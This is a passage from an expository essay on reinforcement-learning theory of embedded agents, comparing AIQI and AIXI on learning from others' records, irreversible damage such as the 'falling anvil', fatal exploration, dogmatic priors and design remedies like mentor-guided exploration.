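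φ* can be complicated even when the environment is simple. Suppose the solvent is harmless, but AIQI hasn't yet learned that work earns a reward. At first, the total after using the solvent is sometimes 1 and sometimes 6. Once AIQI has learned to work, the total is nearly always 6. To be correct throughout, φ* has to reflect when and how AIQI learns this, even though the environment never changes.

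As with Joint AIXI, adding more predictors to the class makes the agent harder to compute. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth, which requires AIQI to be able to break ties at random. They remark that AIQI, unlike AIXI, has to deal with self-reference, and connect this difference to embedded agency.

Leaving out the model of the environment makes the agent's own behaviour part of what the agent has to predict, so the problem of self-reference remains. But φ* only has to give the right probabilities for returns. It doesn't have to represent AIQI as a physical object with hardware that could break.

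### Tests on small games

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that runs on an ordinary computer. It predicts returns using context tree weighting, a fast method that predicts each bit of a sequence from the bits just before it and averages over contexts of different lengths. They compared this version with an existing approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to model the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

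The two agents played three small games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a simplified form of poker with three cards, and a task of reaching a goal on a four-by-four grid. Each experiment used eight random seeds. With the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three games.

The comparison favours AIQI because AIQI doesn't plan. The AIXI approximation ran 200 simulations for each decision in the first two games and 40 on the grid. AIQI could decide much faster, and its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the AIXI approximation. Kim and Lee point out that the AIXI approximation can play optimally if it has orders of magnitude more computing time. The experiments therefore show that AIQI can save computation, but they don't show that it learns more from each step.

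The experiments also don't directly test the theorems. Kim and Lee set N equal to H, which leaves out the extra space that the proof needs. The predictors also see only 32 to 96 past bits, depending on the game. AIQI's behaviour depends on everything it has learned, so the class of such predictors probably doesn't contain φ*. None of the games involves damage to the agent.

### Learning from someone else's record

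AIQI can do badly when another policy chose the actions in its history, as when a company gives a new robot the records of an older one. A policy is called self-optimizing if its value approaches the best possible value as such a history grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one.

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a Bayesian planner like AIXI has this property whenever any policy does. The past actions can be arbitrary. The planner maximises its average value over all the environments it considers, so its average shortfall can't be larger than another policy's. Even if its whole shortfall came from the true environment, we would have

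shortfall in the true environment ≤ the other policy's average shortfall / weight of the true environment

If the other policy has an average shortfall of 0.001 and the true environment has a weight of 0.2, the planner's shortfall is at most 0.005. Hutter shows that the weight of the true environment almost surely doesn't shrink to zero. So if the other policy's shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment, the planner's does too.

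Some classes of environments have no self-optimizing policy. Hutter shows that one exists for decision processes in which some policy keeps returning to every state, but his result for discounted rewards requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. Ordinary discounting by a fixed factor doesn't meet this condition.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI isn't self-optimizing. In their talk, Kim and Lee illustrate the proof with a game in which the player chooses 0 or 1 twice:

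| First choice | Second choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose that when the previous player started with 0, he followed it with 1 only one time in twenty. Starting with 0 therefore earned him 0.05 on average, compared with 0.1 for starting with 1. AIQI learns these averages from his record and starts with 1. AIXI learns what each pair of choices earns, so it plans to choose 0 and then 1, for a reward of 1. A longer record of the same player doesn't help AIQI, because its predictions about him are already correct but don't cover what AIQI could earn by following 0 with 1 more often than he did.

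We can use the solvent to show that the same feature gives AIQI the right answer about damage. This argument is an inference from the definitions and not a result of Kim and Lee's. Suppose the solvent is harmless and a lazy human operator controls the robot. After using the solvent, he makes the robot idle four times in five. When he doesn't use it, he always makes the robot work. A log of movements then looks exactly like that of a damaged robot that always intends to work. These are the values each agent would learn for the solvent:

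| Why the robot idled | Correct value | AIXI, log of movements | AIXI, log of commands | AIQI, either log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged motors | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lazy operator | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The damaged robot will go on idling as often as before, but a robot that takes over from the operator can work every time. In both cases, AIQI expects the old pattern to continue, while AIXI with a log of movements expects its future self to choose the best action. AIQI is therefore right about the damaged robot, and AIXI is right about the robot that takes over. No agent could be right about both using only the log of movements, because the two logs are identical.

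A log of commands distinguishes the two cases because it records that the damaged robot was told to work and the operator's robot was told to idle. AIXI then gets both values right, but AIQI still gets 2 for both because its target is the total, which doesn't depend on who chose to idle. So an agent can count damage and still learn from others if it has an accurate record of what somebody chose and what actually happened.

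Once AIQI controls the robot, it should eventually correct its mistake, because it will sometimes try the solvent at random and can then work and earn 6. But the correction could take a long time. If the operator used the solvent 1,000 times, a learner that took plain averages would need 3,000 of its own trials with the solvent before the average reached 5. With τ = 0.01, it would try the solvent about once every 200 trials, so it would need roughly 600,000 trials in total. AIQI would probably need fewer, because its class includes predictors in which the totals change when the operator leaves.

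Kim and Lee's optimality theorems for AIQI, like those about Self-AIXI, assume that the agent's own policy chose every action in the history, so they don't cover the damaged robot with a log of movements. AIQI gets the correct value of 2 by learning the averages, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

Kim and Lee suggest temporal-difference targets as future work and connect them with the self-optimizing property. If AIQI used Q-learning's target, it would presumably learn to value the operator's solvent at 6. With a log of movements, it would also value the damaging solvent at 6.

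### Assumptions without a stated prior

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that every learning method a computer can run makes restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and not others. He supports this with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computer program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the program gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence follows a computable rule, but the program never learns to predict it. For example, a program that always expects the last bit to repeat would fail on 010101.

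The argument applies even if the programmer has not stated a prior. Sterkenburg notes that prediction rules correspond to probability distributions over whole sequences. If a rule gives a probability to each next bit, we can multiply these to get the probability of any sequence. With minor exceptions, the rule is equivalent to a distribution that a Bayesian could have started with.

The commuter's update rule also contains assumptions of this kind. If she takes a plain average of all her drives, she gives every morning equal weight, which makes sense if traffic conditions never change. If she uses a fixed step size of 0.2 instead, an estimate loses about 90% of its influence after ten more mornings. This rule suits a typical driving time that drifts at random, even if she has never thought about drift. Under standard assumptions about random variation, it is eventually the best rule for someone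 who believes that the drift's daily variance is one twentieth of the variance of the ordinary differences between mornings.

In the computable version of AIQI, the limit on past bits is an assumption too. If the predictors use only the last 32 bits, which cover just a few trials of the solvent task, they couldn't learn that the mechanic comes on every hundredth trial unless something in the recent history showed it.

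Sterkenburg concludes that a Bayesian analysis lets us locate a method's assumptions in its prior. But he considers predictors that don't affect the sequence they predict. An agent also needs a rule for turning predictions into choices, and this rule can contain its own assumptions. For example, AIXI and Self-AIXI can have the same beliefs about the environment and still value the solvent at 6 and 2 respectively.

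In AIQI, a prior can sometimes compensate for the target. Suppose AIQI has learned from the lazy operator's log and is about to take over. One of its return-predictors predicts that the totals after the solvent will still average 2. Another predicts that they will rise to 6 as soon as the operator leaves. If the second has weight u, AIQI values the solvent at 2 + 4u, so it uses the solvent at once if u is above three quarters. The two predictors make the same predictions for every trial in the operator's log, so the log can't change their relative weights. Until AIQI tries the solvent itself, those weights depend entirely on the prior.

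## Damage that ends learning: the falling anvil

AIQI can find out whether the operator's solvent is safe by trying it, but only because the robot survives the attempt. Suppose there is also a lever that drops an anvil on the robot's computer. After one pull, the robot makes no more observations or choices and earns no more reward.

### The update that never happens

Every update target described so far includes something that arrives after the action, such as the next state or a completed return. Once the anvil falls, the robot receives nothing more, so its estimate for the lever stays at the starting value. Even if the robot made one last update as the anvil fell, it would have no later choices to apply it to.

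When the robot pulls the lever therefore depends heavily on the starting values in its table. If every entry starts at 0 and the other actions earn rewards, the robot pulls the lever only when it explores. Some designers start every entry at a high value so that the learner tries each action at least once, but here the robot would soon pull the lever and be destroyed.

In simulated training, the simulator solves the problem by detecting the robot's destruction, marking the episode as over and putting the robot back at the start. By convention, everything after the end of an episode has a value of zero, so Q-learning's target for pulling the lever is just the immediate reward. If that reward is 1 and working earns 5, the robot learns not to pull the lever.

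A value of zero after the anvil falls is sometimes too high to deter the robot from dropping it. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step in a maze, and the exit is 20 steps away. Walking out gives a total of −20, while pulling the lever that drops the anvil gives only −1, so the robot learns to pull the lever. The designer then has to add a terminal reward, such as −100 whenever the anvil falls.

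In both cases, the experimenter stands outside the robot's world, survives the accident and records the loss. A factory with a hundred robots can do something similar. If an anvil crushes one, an engineer can enter the loss in the tables of the other ninety-nine. This helps the surviving robots but not the crushed one.

A Bayesian agent also needs an observation before it can update, so it must give the danger enough weight before the first pull. AIXI can at least represent a world that ends. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's environments may stop producing percepts, and that one can read this as the agent's death, though they treat it mainly as a technical device. In their formula, percepts that never arrive add nothing to the expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so death is worth 0, the worst possible value.

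That result depends on the range of the rewards. If a designer subtracted 1 from every reward, so that they ran from −1 to 0, death would have the best possible value. If the designer normalised the mixture, as in the repair for Joint AIXI, the agent would never expect its percepts to stop.

### Does the agent need to know that it is a machine?

Some commenters on Bensinger's posts argue that the anvil problem is the ordinary difficulty of learning by trial and error when some errors are permanent, and that it has nothing to do with whether an agent can represent itself. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Without this assumption, the commenters say, a learner needs supervision or prior knowledge, such as people's inborn sense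 that losing a finger would be bad.

Bensinger replies that no living person has experienced death, but people still predict and avoid it, partly by watching what happens to others. As in the earlier example of the stranger and the drug, they apply this evidence to themselves because they think they are the same kind of thing as the people they observe.

We can test the commenters' view by removing the self-change. Suppose the lever closes the factory for good but leaves the robot unharmed. The robot goes on observing and updating but never earns another reward. It loses as much reward as it would from the anvil, and a perfect model of its own hardware would not have helped it avoid the mistake.

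AIXI's planner also handles the anvil better than the solvent. With a log of movements, AIXI overvalues the solvent because it assumes that it will itself still work afterwards. After the anvil, no action earns any reward, so the maximum value over its later actions is 0. If AIXI gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the anvil ends all reward, it will leave the lever alone, even though it doesn't model itself as a machine.

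The commenters seem right that an agent can avoid the anvil without a self-model, but they leave open where the weight should come from when nobody has built it in. Xia, AIXI's defender in *The Problem with AIXI*, points out that after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI would expect 2 and then a row of zeros, so it can predict a permanent end. Bensinger answers that a real history is much less regular, with many ups and downs, and that every punishment in it has eventually stopped. Someone who kept burning and cutting herself in unlikely ways while making toast still wouldn't conclude that the universe would end at her next attempt.

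Evidence about other agents could supply the missing weight. Suppose a robot has watched eight others pull such levers, and all eight stopped for good. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a probability of 9/10 that the next machine of this kind will stop too. If the robot gives weight s to being a machine of this kind, its estimate of its own risk is at least 0.9 × s, which is 0.45 when s = 0.5. If s = 0, the evidence does not change its estimate, however many others it sees crushed.

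One commenter on the dialogue suggests how several copies of AIXItl might learn that they are alike. They would share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each could read the others' observations and rewards. The shortest program that produces all these records might compute each one the same way. If an anvil then turned one copy's record into garbage, the others would have a reason to avoid anvils.

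The reply was that a copy that sees its twin destroyed still receives percepts, so the destruction is another observation, and that AIXItl is too large to fit in its own hypothesis class. The point about size seems weaker, because a program can predict that rewards stop when an anvil falls without simulating AIXItl. But the surviving copy's own record has never ended, so a program that makes an exception for that copy fits the evidence equally well. Only the programs' lengths, which determine their prior weights, favor one over the other.

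Bensinger's reply therefore identifies a useful kind of prior knowledge, but an agent still needs that knowledge from the start. If s is above zero, the agent can learn from other agents' accidents what could happen to itself. This would be little help to a robot that was alone in the world and had never seen anything crushed.

Q-learning has nothing that corresponds to s. Another robot's accident affects a Q-learner's table only if an engineer enters it, and an engineer who does so assumes that the two robots are alike.

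### How long a curious robot lasts

Suppose the robot never pulls the lever on purpose, but on 1% of steps it chooses at random among its ten actions, which include the lever. Its risk of pulling the lever is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, so the probability that it is still running after t steps is 0.999ᵗ. At one step per second, this is about 37% after 17 minutes (1,000 steps) and 0.7% after 83 minutes (5,000 steps). AIQI never stops exploring either, and lowering its exploration rate would only delay the accident.

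A designer could instead let the exploration rate fall over time:

| Exploration rate at step t | Random choices ever made, on average | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 1 million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No limit | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 1/t | No limit | 47% | 24% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

With a rate of 1/t, random choices become very rare, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that such an agent still explores infinitely often, so it eventually pulls the lever. With a rate of 1/t², the robot will probably survive, but it makes fewer than two random choices on average in its whole life, so it would probably miss most of the good actions as well as the fatal one.

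### Optimal agents and curious cats

Methods of exploration more sophisticated than random choice can also be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose value approaches the best value still possible, with probability 1, in every computable environment. AIQI has a slightly weaker guarantee, since it only has to come within ε of that value.

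They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that after some point the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about. One such event is the agent's own destruction. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries something, such as walking along the edge of a roof, only n times, even though it keeps getting the opportunity.
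2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until attempt n + 1, and then pays the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out.
3. If that environment were the real one, the agent would fall short of the best possible value forever. To keep its guarantee, it therefore has to go on trying everything it keeps getting the opportunity to try.
4. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least δ, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With δ = 0.01, it is already below 1% after 500 walks.

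One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on flying for the rest of his life. A child with the optimality guarantee would eventually jump.

The result covers every agent that researchers had proved asymptotically optimal, including ones that explore only when they expect to learn something. Even a crushed robot satisfies the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, because no policy could do better from its position. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers in safe exploration need a different goal.

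The theorem doesn't estimate how long an agent will last, so a robot that retires after ten years might never have an accident. The theorem's alternative to destruction is incapacitation, a term Cohen and colleagues would apply even to a robot that had removed every hazard from its surroundings, because its destruction would then be inaccessible. They defend the word by pointing out that an agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer harm itself; psychiatric hospitals, for example, worry even about patients having pens.

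The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer could exclude worlds in which a walk along a roof leads to endless reward. The agent would then lose its guarantee for those worlds, and its safety would depend on what the designer had excluded.

### A prior that experience never corrects

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it can stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two buttons. The first always pays 0.5. The second has an even chance of never paying; otherwise, it starts paying 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

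If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never presses the button again and won't find out if it starts giving rewards at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

The same caution can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the solvent is either harmless or fatal, and the robot gives weight w to "fatal". If the solvent is fatal, using it gives a reward of 1 and then destroys the robot. If it is harmless, using it gives a reward of 6 in every trial. Leaving it alone gives 5 per trial. If the robot plans for n trials, the expected total reward is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 6n for using the solvent and 5n for leaving it alone. The robot uses the solvent only if w is below n/(6n − 1),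 which is about one sixth for large n.

| Weight on "fatal" | If the solvent is fatal | If the solvent is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Destroyed in the first trial | Earns 6 per trial |
| 0.3 | Earns 5 per trial | Earns 5 per trial |

With a weight of 0.3, the robot never touches the solvent. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for a robot that leaves it alone, so the weight is still 0.3 after a million trials. If the solvent is harmless, the robot loses 1 per trial and never finds out. With a weight of 0.1, the robot touches the solvent, and if the solvent is fatal, it cannot learn from the mistake.

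Leike and Hutter show that a prior can enforce a whole policy in this way. Take any computable policy π, such as "always idle", and AIXI's usual mixture ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior combines the two with these relative weights:

weight of ν = 1/(1 + ε), weight of ξ = ε/(1 + ε)

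With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the weight, so deviating from π is worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will follow π as long as ξ predicts a value above 0.01 for π. While AIXI follows π, the two parts predict the same percepts, so their weights never change.

This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it has a grain of truth in any of them, but that doesn't help with actions AIXI never takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ itself.

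AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of its hypotheses. For pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI can score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure where another version of AIXI scores the maximum. They construct these priors deliberately, so their proof doesn't show that a natural choice of programming language would cause such trouble. But a prior weight of only 0.3 was enough to cause trouble for the cautious robot.

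More exploration can correct a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it, but in Cohen and colleagues' analysis this is one of the methods that lead to destruction or incapacity. No exploration rate suits both the harmless and the fatal solvent, so the designer has to know something about which one the robot is likely to meet.

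### What designers can do

Some proposals change the prior directly. Xia suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Bensinger objects that the designer would have to list every sequence of camera images that might come just before death.

Xia also suggests starting AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. The false data would give AIXI something like a dogmatic prior. Bensinger replies that a fear strong enough to stop AIXI from testing it may also spread to harmless things, and that AIXI may test a weaker fear.

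Pain acts through the reward. It works best when brief contact with a hazard hurts and only prolonged contact kills. It is less useful for a robot that rescues mountain climbers, because the robot has to work near cliff edges without falling off. Punishing it for going near an edge would stop it from doing its job.

The size of the penalty matters too. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to a reward of 1,000 at the bottom of the cliff, it values jumping at 10, and a penalty of 5 won't prevent it from jumping. Bensinger suggests that the penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward the robot could still earn, in which case avoiding the penalty might dominate everything it does.

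Supervised early training affects the learner mainly through its data, because the supervisor controls which experiences it has. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time they stop watching her, she should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

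The agent Mentee lets a mentor explore for it. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor eventually, with a probability of asking for help that falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, rewards and inescapable traps that gave −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of steps. But its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it is safe overall.

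Harmless tampering, such as the electrodes in Wyeth's proposal for hardened AIXI, also acts through the data, but the agent recovers from every test. After 98 tests, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of recovering from the next one. An agent that treated an anvil as another test would therefore become bolder with each recovery. Tampering helps only an agent whose prior favours a physical explanation of the tests.

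Records of other agents' accidents are also data, and unlike an agent's own history, they can include deaths. An agent with a suitable prior can use them directly, and an engineer can enter them in a Q-learner's table. But the records may not apply to a new model of agent. If its computer has a steel case, it might survive the anvil even though eight predecessors were crushed, but it can't safely find out by pulling the lever.
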